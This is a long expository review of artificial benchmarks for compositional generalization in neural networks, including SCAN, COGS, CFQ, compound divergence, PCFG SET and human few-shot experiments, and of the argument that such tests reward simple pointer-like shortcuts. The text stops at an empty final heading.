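# Artificial tests of compositional generalization and whether their results carry over to natural language

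## What compositional generalization is and how artificial tests measure it

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who knows "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" can carry out "jump twice" on first hearing it. Researchers usually test neural networks for this ability on artificial data, with inputs and outputs that a program generates from hand-written rules. They disagree about what a good score on such data means. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) showed that a network can get a perfect score on rule-generated commands by moving a pointer along the command and translating word by word, a crude method that would be useless for most real sentences. Some researchers see this as a fault to repair in an otherwise sound kind of test, while others doubt that such scores carry over to human language at all.

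Such a method is usually called a shortcut, meaning a simple rule that gives right answers on the training and test data but is not the ability the test's designers wanted to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) adds that shortcuts do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use.

The tests are based on compositionality, a principle from philosophy and linguistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) defines it as the thesis that the meanings of an expression's parts, together with the way they are combined, determine what the whole expression means. Defenders argue that it explains why people can understand a very large, perhaps infinite, number of sentences they have never encountered (productivity). They also argue that it explains why people who understand one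 sentence can usually understand others that rearrange its parts (systematicity). For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Opponents point to expressions whose meaning seems to shift with the speaker's intentions or the surrounding words. The principle also has a stricter (local) version, in which only an expression's immediate parts count, and a looser (global) version without that restriction.

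Compositional generalization is a property of a learner, unlike compositionality, which is a property of a language. In the narrow sense defined in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026), a model generalizes compositionally if it learns from examples how sentence structures map to meanings and can then interpret structures it has not seen. The paper notes that researchers rarely use the term this narrowly and often assume that a task is compositional without checking in what sense.

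Any such test divides its dataset into training and test examples, a division called a split. A random split puts the same kinds of combination in both sets, whereas a compositional split keeps certain combinations out of the training set but leaves their parts in it.

### SCAN

The best-known artificial test is SCAN, a set of navigation commands paired with action sequences. Lake and Baroni built it in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) to test an argument experimentally. Jerry Fodor and others had argued since the 1980s that neural networks cannot capture systematic compositionality because they learn associations.

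SCAN's grammar is small enough to describe in full. It has four action verbs (walk, look, run, jump) and a fifth verb, "turn", which needs a direction. Any of the five can take "left" or "right", and "opposite" or "around" can come before the direction. That gives 34 basic phrases, made up of four bare verbs and ten phrases each of the types "jump left", "jump opposite left" and "jump around left". Each phrase can appear alone or with "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102. A command is either one of these 102 or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102², or 20,910, commands. The input vocabulary has 13 words, and the output vocabulary has six actions.

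A set of interpretation functions gives every command exactly one correct output. Writing m(x) for the actions that x stands for, the main ones are these:

```
m(jump)             = JUMP
m(u left)           = LTURN m(u)
m(u opposite left)  = LTURN LTURN m(u)
m(u around left)    = LTURN m(u) LTURN m(u) LTURN m(u) LTURN m(u)
m(x twice)          = m(x) m(x)
m(x and y)          = m(x) m(y)
m(x after y)        = m(y) m(x)
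```

In the command "jump opposite left after walk twice", the word "after" joins two phrases and reverses their order, so the actions for "walk twice" come first. The rule for "twice" turns "walk twice" into WALK WALK. The rule for "opposite left" produces two left turns, enough to face backward, followed by the verb's own action, which gives LTURN LTURN JUMP. The full answer is WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP. The rules apply to "jump" exactly as they apply to "run" or any other verb, so a learner that had found them would need to see "jump" only once, alone, to use it everywhere.

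Lake and Baroni gave the task to sequence-to-sequence models, networks that read one string and write another, as in machine translation. The network's encoder reads the command word by word and builds an internal representation of it, and its decoder writes the actions one at a time. Some of their networks also had attention, which lets the decoder draw on particular input words at each step instead of relying on one summary of the whole command. This in effect aligns each piece of output with the piece of input it comes from. They scored outputs by exact match, which counts an output as right only if the entire sequence equals the reference, so one missing turn in a sequence of 40 actions makes the whole answer wrong.

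They trained 180 variants of recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one step at a time) on each of several splits. The accuracies below are for the best variant on each split, averaged over five training runs.

On the "simple" split, which randomly assigns 80% of the commands to training, the highest-scoring network got 99.8% of the test commands right. The network with the best overall record still reached about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands.

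The length split used the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions for training and the 3,920 that need 24 to 48 for testing. Every word and rule in the test also appeared in training, but the best accuracy was 20.8%.

In the "jump" split, the training data included "jump" only as a one-word command, repeated many times, along with the full range of commands for the other verbs. The test set contained all 7,706 longer commands with "jump" in them, and the best network got 1.2% right. The "turn left" split had the same design, with "turn left" as the isolated command, and the best network on that split got 90.3% right.

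Lake and Baroni's explanation for that gap is persuasive. The action LTURN appears throughout the training outputs, because "walk left" and "run around left" also produce it, so the networks had many examples of how to use it in longer sequences. JUMP appeared in training only as the answer to the single word "jump". Even with "turn left", one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong, which is hard to imagine in a person who had understood either. The networks could learn to use "jump" in longer commands, but they needed many examples to do it well. With 8 different longer "jump" commands in training, accuracy on the rest was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%.

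A small translation experiment in the same paper suggested that the problem was not limited to SCAN. Lake and Baroni trained a network on 10,000 short English–French sentence pairs. It reached a BLEU score of 28.6. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, usually on a scale up to 100. They then retrained the network with the invented sentence "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste") added 1,000 times. Of eight new sentences such as "he is daxy" and "you are very daxy", it translated one correctly. This part of the evidence has held up less well, and much of the original failure seems to have come from how the network was trained. Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more careful training procedure, which stopped once performance on held-back examples no longer improved, and their network got about 71% of the "daxy" sentences right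 from English to French.

By 2020, several specialized architectures had reached 100% on multiple SCAN splits, according to *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020). Researchers still use SCAN. For example, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) uses the split with an isolated verb to check that its training setup reproduces earlier results.

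### COGS and CFQ

SCAN's commands cover a very small part of English, and its outputs are lists of movements. Two later datasets are closer to ordinary language because they use semantic parsing, the task of converting a sentence into a formal expression of its meaning. This expression, called a logical form, can be a logical formula or a database query.

For *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) generated English sentences from a grammar. They estimate that its sentence types account for 70–80% of naturally occurring English sentences. The logical form for "A hedgehog ate the cake" has four parts, two of which introduce the cake, `*cake(x_4)`, and the hedgehog, `hedgehog(x_1)`. The numbers are word positions, counting from zero, and the asterisk marks a noun with "the". The other two describe the eating event, x_2. The hedgehog is its agent, the one who acts (`eat.agent(x_2, x_1)`), and the cake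 is its theme, the thing acted on (`eat.theme(x_2, x_4)`).

In the COGS training data, "hedgehog" appears in one sentence, as the subject. The test contains sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. Kim and Linzen call this lexical generalization, because a known word appears in a known structure where it has not occurred before. In structural generalization, the arrangement of phrases is itself new. In training, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), but in the test they modify subjects ("The cake on the table burned"). Another structural case nests clauses inside clauses, up to two levels deep in training and from three to twelve in the test. COGS has 24,155 training examples and 21 kinds of generalization, with 1,000 test sentences each. Eighteen of the 21 are lexical and three are structural, so the average score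 mostly measures lexical generalization. The first models Kim and Linzen tried got 96–99% on ordinary test sentences and 16–35% on the generalization set, with the structural cases at or near zero.

CFQ, short for Compositional Freebase Questions, is the largest of the artificial datasets here. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, used 443 rules to generate 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, each with a query in SPARQL, a database query language. The queries run against Freebase, a large public collection of facts. With a placeholder for the person's name, a short example looks like this:

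```
Was M0 a screenwriter
select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}
```

The paper's title describes the data as realistic, which is true compared with SCAN, but the longer questions still sound computer-generated. For example, a random sample that Keysers and colleagues print includes "Was Eric Massa a cinematographer's parent's sibling's American sibling?"

Exact match on CFQ marks a query wrong if it has the right conditions in a different order, even though the order often doesn't affect the result. Keysers and colleagues checked how often this happened, together with harmless repetitions of a condition, and found it in 0.6–1.8% of test examples on one of their hardest splits, too few to change the overall findings for the models they tested.

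### Two human-written datasets

Human-written data here means text that people produced, even if a researcher later chose how to divide it. Its most important difference from program-generated data is what Shaw and colleagues call natural language variation, the many ways people can express the same meaning. A program with one rule for cities always writes "cities", whereas some people write "towns".

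GeoQuery is the older and smaller of the two datasets that recur in this debate. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Welcome to Geoquery!* page, it pairs 880 English questions about US geography with formal queries to a database of about 800 facts. In the version that *Learning to Generalize Compositionally by Transferring Across Semantic Parsing Tasks* (2021) uses, the question "what states border m0", where m0 stands for a place name, has the logical form `intersection(state, next_to_2(m0))`.

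Spider is larger and more varied. For *Spider*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had 11 students spend about 1,000 hours writing 10,181 questions and 5,693 different queries in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. The questions and queries cover 200 databases on subjects from concerts to car makers. One easy question is how many cars have more than four cylinders, and the matching query counts the rows of the table `cars_data` where `cylinders > 4`.

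The students used no templates, but they were instructed to cover a list of SQL constructions, avoid vague questions and questions that need outside knowledge, and use one query pattern where several would work. Spider's questions are therefore tidier than what people would type into a real search box. Spider's scoring is more forgiving than CFQ's because Yu and colleagues compare queries clause by clause and ignore order where it makes no difference.

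Neither dataset was originally designed to test compositional generalization. Yu and colleagues count only 247 distinct queries behind GeoQuery's questions, so an ordinary split puts the same queries in both the training and test sets, and a model can do well by matching questions to queries it has memorized. To test compositional generalization with such data, researchers have to split it differently. A template split keeps every query pattern in the test set out of the training set, while a length split trains on short examples and tests on long ones.

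*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) still treats SCAN, COGS, CFQ and GeoQuery as the standard benchmarks. All are artificial except GeoQuery, which is human-written.

### Compound divergence

The splits so far depend on someone's judgment about which combinations to hold back. Keysers and colleagues set out to measure how compositional a split is. They distinguish atoms, the basic elements of an example, from compounds, the ways in which atoms combine. In their illustration, the training questions could include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and a test question could be "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The atoms in the test question are all familiar from training, but their combination is new. A good split should keep the distribution of atoms nearly the same in training and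 test while making the distributions of compounds as different as possible.

Compound divergence measures the second of these. If p is the relative frequency of a given combination in training and q its relative frequency in the test, then

$$D = 1 - \sum p^{0.1} q^{0.9}$$

where the sum runs over all combinations. (In practice each combination also gets a weight, to avoid counting a small combination again whenever it sits inside a larger one.) D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no combination in common.

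Because the exponents are unequal, D is much higher when a combination is missing from training than when it is only rare. Suppose there are only two combinations, with frequencies 0.8 and 0.2 in training and the reverse in the test. The sum is about 0.23 + 0.70, so D is only about 0.07 even though the proportions are reversed. Now suppose that the two are equally common in the test but training contains only one of them. The missing combination contributes nothing to the sum, the other contributes 0.5 to the power 0.9, or about 0.54, and D is about 0.46. If the missing combination made up just 1% of the training data, D would fall to about 0.13. Keysers and colleagues intended this effect, because they cared more about whether a combination appeared in training at all than about how often it appeared.

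They then wrote a procedure that searches for splits with the highest compound divergence it can find while keeping the distributions of atoms almost equal. On CFQ, these maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits have divergences of about 0.7, compared with 0.00 for a random split. Three architectures that scored above 95% on the random split averaged below 20% on the MCD splits. Across many CFQ splits, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11–22%. On SCAN, accuracy also fell as compound divergence rose.

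Computing divergence this way requires the rules that generated each example, and human-written questions have none. Shaw and colleagues instead computed it from the outputs alone, and called the resulting splits target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) splits. In a GeoQuery query, for example, `longest` and `river` are atoms and `longest(river)` is a compound. The table gives their measurements, along with the accuracy of T5-Base, a pretrained model (one first trained on a large general body of text and then adapted to the task).

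| Dataset | Split | Compound divergence | Test examples with an atom absent from training | T5-Base accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | Standard | 0.03 | 0.3% | 92.9% |
| GeoQuery | Template | 0.07 | 0.9% | 87.0% |
| GeoQuery | Length | 0.17 | 4.3% | 39.1% |
| GeoQuery | TMCD | 0.19 | 0% | 54.3% |
| Spider | Random | 0.03 | 6.2% | 82.0% |
| Spider | Template | 0.08 | 30.3% | 59.2% |
| Spider | Length | 0.08 | 27.4% | 49.0% |
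| Spider | TMCD | 0.18 | 0% | 60.9% |

The divergences are much lower than CFQ's 0.7, but the comparison means little because the two sets of numbers use different definitions of a combination. Within the table, divergence predicts difficulty poorly. Spider's length split has less than half the divergence of its TMCD split but is clearly harder for T5-Base. This is partly because more than a quarter of the examples in the length split contain an atom absent from the training data, which is a different problem from new combinations, and partly because T5 rarely produces outputs longer than those in its training data. Keysers and colleagues had found the same exception on CFQ, where the split by output length was harder than its divergence predicted.

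Kim and Linzen instead object that a split chosen to maximize a number need not correspond to any difference a linguist would recognize. In COGS, they held out specific combinations of words and grammatical roles completely and did not try to match the frequencies of the parts.

More recently, Moisio and colleagues also questioned whether compound divergence explains why these tests are hard. They generated over a hundred variants of SCAN and more varied versions of COGS, changing how many different rules build each type of phrase. For example, one rule builds "a cat" and "the mice", and another builds "a cat on a mat". Transformers (networks built around attention) generalized better when the training data contained more rules of a type, and this held equally for lexical and structural cases. Moisio and colleagues point out that this result contradicts the divergence explanation.

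## The case for artificial tests

One argument for artificial tests is that ordinary text makes it hard to tell whether a system generalizes compositionally. A system that correctly translates a new sentence may have worked out the meaning from the parts, or it may have seen a sentence in training that differs by one word. Nobody chooses which combinations of words a large corpus contains, and researchers usually split the corpus at random, so many test sentences closely resemble training sentences. Ordinary text also contains ambiguity and errors and draws on knowledge of the world, so a model can fail or succeed for reasons other than composition.

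Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, argue that neither good nor bad results on natural data show whether a model is capable of composition. A capable model may do badly because the data contained too little to teach it composition, while another may do well by memorizing a lot and filling the gaps with rules of thumb.

### Control over what a model has seen

When rules generate the data, researchers can count exactly what a model has seen in training. Lake and Baroni did this for SCAN's random split, on which their best networks were almost perfect. The test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was new, but 83 training commands began the same way and 83 ended the same way. Even when they cut the training data to 2% of all commands, every test phrase without "and" or "after" had also appeared in training, on average eight times.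 So a model can score highly on new sentences whose combinations are hardly new. Such overlap is much harder to check in English, which has no complete list of parts and rules.

Kim and Linzen give the same reason for generating COGS from a grammar, and add that a program can produce constructions too rare to appear reliably in a corpus. They could also vary the amount of evidence, and scores on the lexical cases rose significantly when they gave their models 100 training examples of each key word instead of one. Keysers and colleagues were more concerned with progress in the field. They argue that it is hard to find improvements, or to tell whether they work, without a realistic and comprehensive test of compositional generalization.

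Control over the test data can also help researchers identify what a model got wrong. In SCAN, "jump around right" takes eight actions, so "jump around right thrice" should take 24. *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a model could instead apply "thrice" to "right" first, giving three right turns and a jump, and then repeat that four times for "around", for a total of 16 actions. The length split's training set excludes commands like this because they require too many actions, so a model that applies the rules in the wrong order can still get every training example right. Chen and colleagues saw this happen when they removed the part of their system that groups similar words, such as "twice" and "thrice". Two of five training runs still scored 100% on the test, while the other three scored about 20%.

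The same argument appears in current work on images. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) present a program that changes colored shapes on a grid using 28 basic transformations, such as moving and rotating them. They kept the pictures abstract so that visual complexity could not explain a failure. Their models did well on familiar combinations of transformations but consistently failed on new ones. For their main experiments they trained small models from scratch, partly because it is often unclear what data large pretrained models were trained on. The argument from control depends on this choice, because holding a combination out of the training set achieves little if the model has already seen it elsewhere.

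### Five tests instead of one

Hupkes and colleagues thought that researchers disagreed about neural networks partly because they meant different things by "compositional". They collected five meanings from linguistics and philosophy and wrote a test for each.

The five tests were run on an artificial task called PCFG SET, in which each input is an instruction for editing a string of letters. For example, `repeat A B C` gives A B C A B C. `append swap F G H , repeat I J` exchanges the first and last letters of F G H, repeats I J and joins the results, giving H G F I J I J. The dataset has about 100,000 examples, and its designers matched the length and nesting of the inputs to those of English sentences in a translation corpus.

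- Systematicity is the ability to combine parts that have not occurred together. The training data included `swap` and `repeat`, but never `swap repeat`.
- Productivity is the ability to handle longer inputs than those in training. The models trained on inputs with up to eight functions, such as `swap`, and the test inputs had at least nine.
- Substitutivity means that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the meaning unchanged. The researchers introduced `swap_syn`, which does the same as `swap`, and checked whether a model gave the same output for both. In a harder version, the synonym appeared in training only in inputs with no other function.
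- Localism means working out small phrases before the larger phrases that contain them. For `echo append C , prepend B , A`, where `echo` repeats the last letter, the researchers had the model solve `prepend B , A` first (A B), put its answer back into the instruction and carried on to the end (C A B B). They then compared this with the model's answer to the whole instruction at once.
- Overgeneralization is applying a rule to an exception, as children do when they say "goed". In a few training examples, the researchers changed the output of `reverse echo A B C` from C C B A to A B C C. If a model still answered C C B A at some point in training, they took this as evidence that it had learned the rule.

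They ran the tests on a recurrent network, a convolutional network (which combines neighboring words in small windows) and a transformer. In the table, the substitutivity and localism scores measure how often two outputs matched, whether or not they were correct. The overgeneralization score is the highest share of exceptions to which the model applied the rule at any point during training. The other scores are exact-match accuracies.

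| Test | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity, synonym equally common | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, synonym only in short inputs | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralization | 68% | 79% | 88% |

The gap between the first two rows is the main result. Hupkes and colleagues designed the task so that a high score would require recombining parts, yet all three models did much worse on pairs of functions they had not seen together. One explanation they offer is that the models had learned common pairs of functions as single units. The localism errors fit this explanation. A model might solve `reverse echo A B C D E` but not `reverse A B C D E E`, which has the same answer. No function in the training data applied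 directly to more than five letters, and the recurrent network's accuracy fell to zero at six.

Hupkes and colleagues did not tune the models for this task. They present the scores as an illustration of the tests and make no general claim about the three architectures. They also don't treat more overgeneralization as always better, because a good learner has to learn exceptions as well as rules. When exceptions were very rare, the transformer never learned them. Researchers still use the tests. For example, *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) applies four of the five to quantum and neural models, leaving out localism because those models are local by construction.

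### People and networks on the same task

For a long time, claims about how well people generalize rested mostly on thought experiments. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, tested them with a small task modeled on SCAN but in invented words. Participants recruited online saw 14 instructions paired with rows of colored circles. Four words each stood for one color, so "dax" might be red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. The other three words were functions:

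```
dax fep          = RED RED RED
wif blicket dax  = GREEN RED GREEN
dax kiki lug     = BLUE RED
```

The made-up word "fep" triples the color before it, "blicket" alternates the colors on either side, and "kiki" reverses the order of what it joins. Participants saw only two examples of each function before being tested on it. One of the color words appeared only on its own in the examples but was in every test instruction, like "jump" in SCAN.

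People got 84.3% of the answers right when the test involved one function at a time, and 76.0% when they had to combine functions. They got 72.5% right on instructions that needed six circles, when no example had more than four. These figures exclude answers from participants who failed attention checks and from stages in which people had not mastered the examples. With nobody excluded, overall accuracy was 72.0%. Recurrent networks of the kinds that had done best on SCAN, trained on the same 14 examples, never averaged above 2.5%.

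The comparison is uneven because the adults had a lifetime of experience with language and the networks started with none. Lake and colleagues tried to limit the help from English by using functions with no one-word English equivalent, but people still brought strong expectations. When 29 other participants guessed the meanings of invented instructions without seeing any examples, 17 gave each word its own single color and kept the colors in the order of the words. The same expectations caused errors in the main experiment, where about a quarter of all wrong answers treated every word as one color, including the words that stood for functions.

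Four years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, showed that a standard transformer could match people on this task after meta-learning, which means training on many similar small learning problems to get better at solving new ones. Each of the 100,000 training problems had its own randomly generated grammar, a set of worked examples and some questions. None used the grammar from the human experiment. They froze the network's weights for the test, so it had to work out the new words from the 14 examples in its input.

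In its most systematic training run, the network gave the correct answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for people. On the longer outputs, the figures were 77.8% and 72.5%. When the network gave its best answer each time instead of sampling, it got everything right. The human figures appear to come from the 2019 experiment, since the number of participants and the rates of particular errors are identical, so the two papers are not independent evidence about people. It is also unsurprising that the network made some human-like mistakes, because Lake and Baroni deliberately mixed such mistakes into its training answers at about the rate people make them.

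They also adapted the method to SCAN and COGS by repeatedly changing what the words meant during training. On SCAN's "jump" split, the error rate was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for an ordinarily trained transformer. On the 18 lexical cases in COGS, it was 0.87%, compared with 6.08%. But the network got every answer wrong on SCAN's length split and the three structural cases in COGS.

Lake and Baroni attribute these failures to a general limit of the method, which does not automatically handle kinds of generalization the network has not practiced. The network also cannot produce an output symbol it has never been given. They had not tested it on the full complexity of natural language, and they do not suggest that children learn by working through thousands of related grammars.

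### What the training data leaves open

One objection to the "jump" split is that its training data doesn't strictly imply that "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP. "Jump" appears only alone in that data, so a learner could reasonably conclude that it is a different kind of word from "walk" or "run". Baroni accepts this objection in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), and Lake and Baroni had already conceded in 2018 that the split might be too opaque for a computational model.

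Baroni responds with a different SCAN split, which Loula and colleagues designed to give learners plenty of evidence about the words being tested. The training data contains every command except those that combine "around" with "right". A learner sees "around left" many times, and it sees "left" and "right" behave identically everywhere else. Recurrent networks still got only 2.5% of the test commands correct, even less than the 12.5% Baroni reports for "jump". A convolutional network did far better, getting 56.7% on "around right" and 69.2% on "jump", but its errors followed no rule. For example, it could carry out "run around right" but not "walk around right". Lack of evidence about a word therefore can't fully explain the failures.

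The logical point still holds, though, because no finite set of examples rules out an exception. English has many exceptions. People say "Emma gave the museum the book", but "Emma donated the museum the book" sounds wrong, so a learner who extended the pattern to every similar verb would make a mistake. Kim and Linzen acknowledge that COGS includes only cases where the generalization holds. It therefore cannot show whether a model would extend a pattern too far, and artificial tests of this kind favor models with a bias toward regularity.

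Defenders can accept that description and argue that the tests are right to reward this bias, because people have it too. The experiment with invented words is good evidence for this in adults. Kim and Linzen cite studies in which children as young as 20 months used nouns in grammatical roles they had not heard them in. Lake and colleagues add that people who treated each instruction as a whole that could not be broken into parts would have no basis for generalizing.

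The bias should also reduce the amount of training data needed. Someone who learns the adjective "daxy" can immediately use it in any number of sentences, and Lake and Baroni suggested in 2018 that neural networks need so much training text partly because they lack this ability. That is plausible, but their direct evidence was the small translation experiment with "daxy", and better training later removed much of the failure.

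People also don't always follow the rules that define the correct answers. In the 2023 study, a network trained only on strictly rule-based answers predicted people's responses less well than the one whose training included human-like mistakes. The correct answers on an artificial test therefore idealize what people do. That seems acceptable when testing whether a model can follow rules, but less so when testing whether it generalizes like a person.

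### What failing and passing show

The case for artificial tests combines the claim that a model that fails has a real weakness with the claim that a model that passes has a real ability. These claims need separate support.

Failure on SCAN is good evidence that a model, as it was trained, did not extract rules from the examples and apply them to new cases. SCAN has few words, no ambiguity and no exceptions, and its training data illustrates every rule many times, so a model that could learn rules this way ought to find the test easy. The training method matters because an ordinary transformer failed the "jump" split, and meta-learning fixed this without any special architecture. Whether the weakness does any harm in practice is a separate question. Baroni, who helped create SCAN, concluded in 2019 that neural networks were extremely proficient at language without being compositional.

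A pass is much weaker evidence, because a model can pass without the general ability. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) reports that a network built for swapping one basic word for another beat people on part of the invented-word task, where people scored 82.8%, but that hardly makes it better than people at learning language. Chen and colleagues' system got 100% on both SCAN and the invented-word task, but its designers had given it a symbolic machine with built-in operations for storing and joining sequences. Passing one compositional split of SCAN is also little evidence that a model will pass another, since the meta-trained transformer was almost perfect on the "jump" split and got nothing right on longer outputs.

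When Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, they warned that special copying mechanisms, or special ways of setting up the internal representations of new words, might solve SCAN but would be unlikely to help with more general problems.

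## The case that artificial tests reward simple solutions

Lake and Baroni warned about mechanisms that a designer might build into a network. In the same year, Bastings and colleagues, including Baroni, argued that SCAN itself favors simple solutions. Its rules are so shallow that a network could follow all of them by a method that is of little use elsewhere, and one could not tell this from a high score.

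### A pointer and a counter

SCAN phrases nest only to a small, fixed depth, and each command contains at most one "and" or "after". The phrase on each side of that word stands for at most 24 actions, and the two sides' actions don't depend on each other. Bastings and colleagues point out that a network can therefore handle even repetition and reordering by counting.

Take the command "walk around right after jump thrice". A program with a pointer into the command and a counter could carry it out like this:

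1. Find "after" and move the pointer to the phrase behind it, "jump thrice".
2. Set the counter to 3. Write JUMP and count down until the counter reaches zero.
3. Move the pointer to "walk around right" and set the counter to 4. Write RTURN WALK and count down until the counter reaches zero.
4. Stop.

This gives JUMP JUMP JUMP RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK, which is correct. At each step the program needs the pointer's position and the number of repetitions left, but it never needs to look back at the actions it has already written.

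In translation, the right form of a word can depend on words already chosen. For example, "The car is green" can become "la voiture est verte" or "le véhicule est vert" in French, and the form of "green" depends on the noun. Bastings and colleagues call such links between parts of the output target-side dependencies, and SCAN has very few of them.

Whether the pointer program is a shortcut is debatable. It gets every SCAN command right, including the ones that a compositional split holds out, and its second step applies the rule for "thrice" exactly as SCAN's designers intended. A defender of SCAN could say that this is the right way to interpret a very simple language. The criticism still matters, because SCAN can't distinguish this program from a method that would also work where the parts of an output depend on each other.

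### Cutting the decoder off from its own output

Two predictions follow from this analysis. Attention should help on every version of SCAN, because it can serve as the pointer. A weaker decoder should also generalize better, as long as it has attention, because a powerful one may learn accidental patterns in the training outputs, such as which actions tend to follow which.

Bastings and colleagues tested three kinds of recurrent network (a simple one, an LSTM and a GRU), which differ in how they carry information from one step to the next. As predicted, attention raised the SCAN scores of all three on every split where they had not already reached 100%.

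To test the prediction about weaker decoders, Bastings and colleagues removed the decoder's direct access to the last word it wrote. At each step, a decoder with attention normally receives that word, a summary of the relevant input words and its own internal state from the step before. The modified decoder could still count because it kept its internal state.

They also needed a task on which this loss should hurt performance, so they reversed SCAN to make NACS, in which the network reads the actions and has to write a command that produces them. Every command in SCAN has exactly one correct action sequence, but an action sequence often has several correct commands. For example, WALK JUMP can be "walk and jump" or "jump after walk". *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages* (2022) makes the same point in terms of automata theory, noting that a simple machine with one definite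 output for each input can encode SCAN, but that reversing such a machine often makes its output ambiguous.

When a sequence has several correct answers, the decoder needs a memory of what it has already written. For example, LTURN LTURN LTURN LTURN can be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice". "Turn around left" accounts for all four turns, so the decoder should stop after writing it. "Turn opposite left" accounts for only two, so the decoder has to add "twice". Without a memory of whether it wrote "around" or "opposite", the decoder can't determine whether to stop or add "twice".

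Bastings and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule. If X is the command and Y the actions, then

$$p(X \mid Y) \propto p(Y \mid X)\, p(X)$$

In SCAN, the probability of actions Y given a command X, p(Y | X), is trivial because it is 1 for the correct actions and 0 for all others. NACS is difficult because of p(X), the probability of the command X, since the words of a command constrain one another. When scoring NACS, Bastings and colleagues accepted any command that produces the given actions, so a network was not penalized for using "after" where the reference had "and".

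The table gives the GRU's accuracy with attention, averaged over three training runs.

| Split | SCAN, intact | SCAN, link cut | NACS, intact | NACS, link cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ("simple") | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 51.2% |
| "Turn left" | 59.1% | 90.8% | 55.9% | 16.9% |
| Length | 18.1% | 17.8% | 17.2% | 2.0% |
| "Jump" | 12.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The random split supports the argument most clearly. Cutting the link did not reduce the network's accuracy on SCAN but reduced it by about half on NACS, so a network with a perfect SCAN score could still have a serious weakness. On the "turn left" split, the cut raised the SCAN score by more than 30 points and lowered the NACS score by almost 40. Someone choosing between the two networks by their SCAN scores would have picked the one that was much worse at the reversed task.

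### Results that fit less well

The claim that weaker decoders generalize better has mixed support even within SCAN. Cutting the link made almost no difference on the length split, and on "jump" it removed what little success the GRU had. The "turn left" result depends on the type of network. The simple recurrent network improved from 81.1% to 92.0%, but the LSTM fell from 83.8% to 57.6%. The standard deviation between runs on this split was almost 17 points for both the intact GRU and the intact LSTM, and three runs are too few to average out that much variation.

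Cutting the link helped on "jump" once the training data contained enough examples of the word in longer commands. With eight such commands, the GRU's score rose from 88.0% to 99.0% and the LSTM's from 62.2% to 86.1%. With fewer than eight, cutting the link helped in some cases and hurt in others. This pattern makes sense if the pointer method works only after a network has learned that "jump" can go where "walk" goes. The pointer program above presupposes this, and a network can learn little about it from a single isolated command.

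The low scores on the "jump" and length splits also limit what the argument can explain. The pointer program would get 100% on both, so the networks had not learned it, at least not in a form that covered new verbs and longer outputs. Bastings and colleagues showed that SCAN permits a simple solution and that networks can do well on some splits without seeing their own output, but they did not look inside the networks to find out what method the networks used.

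### Translation and the "daxy" test

Bastings and colleagues proposed NACS as the more realistic task and checked this against translation. On Lake and Baroni's short English–French sentences, cutting the link reduced the GRU's BLEU score from 32.1 to 30.2, and from 37.5 to 35.9 in the other direction. Scores fell in all three kinds of network, as predicted, but only slightly. BLEU gives partial credit for correct fragments, whereas a NACS command with one wrong word normally scores zero, so the drops on the two tasks aren't directly comparable. Still, if translation depended on target-side memory as heavily as NACS does, the loss would probably be larger.

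They also report that models that do well on NACS do well at translation. This holds when intact networks are compared with cut ones, but it is less clear among the intact networks. When the training data included 32 longer "jump" commands, the simple recurrent network beat the GRU on NACS by 69.1% to 42.0%, yet it had the lowest translation scores of the three.

Lake and Baroni's network had scored 12.5% on the sentences with the invented word "daxy". The GRU of Bastings and colleagues scored 70.8% on them when translating from English to French and 54.2% from French to English. Bastings and colleagues had trained their network more carefully. They had also added attention, which Lake and Baroni had left out of this experiment, and this made a large difference.

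Even 70.8% may understate how well the network handled the new word. The same kind of network scored 62.5% from English to French on eight new sentences with the ordinary word "tired", so most of the remaining errors with "daxy" probably had little to do with the word being new. Each score covers only 24 translations (eight sentences in three runs), so 70.8% means 17 correct answers.

In this test, cutting the link lowered the English–French score for all three networks. The GRU's score fell to 58.3%, a difference of three sentences. This is very little data, but it agrees with the main claim, because the change that helped most networks with "turn left" in SCAN did not help with a new word in French.

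### High scores without rules

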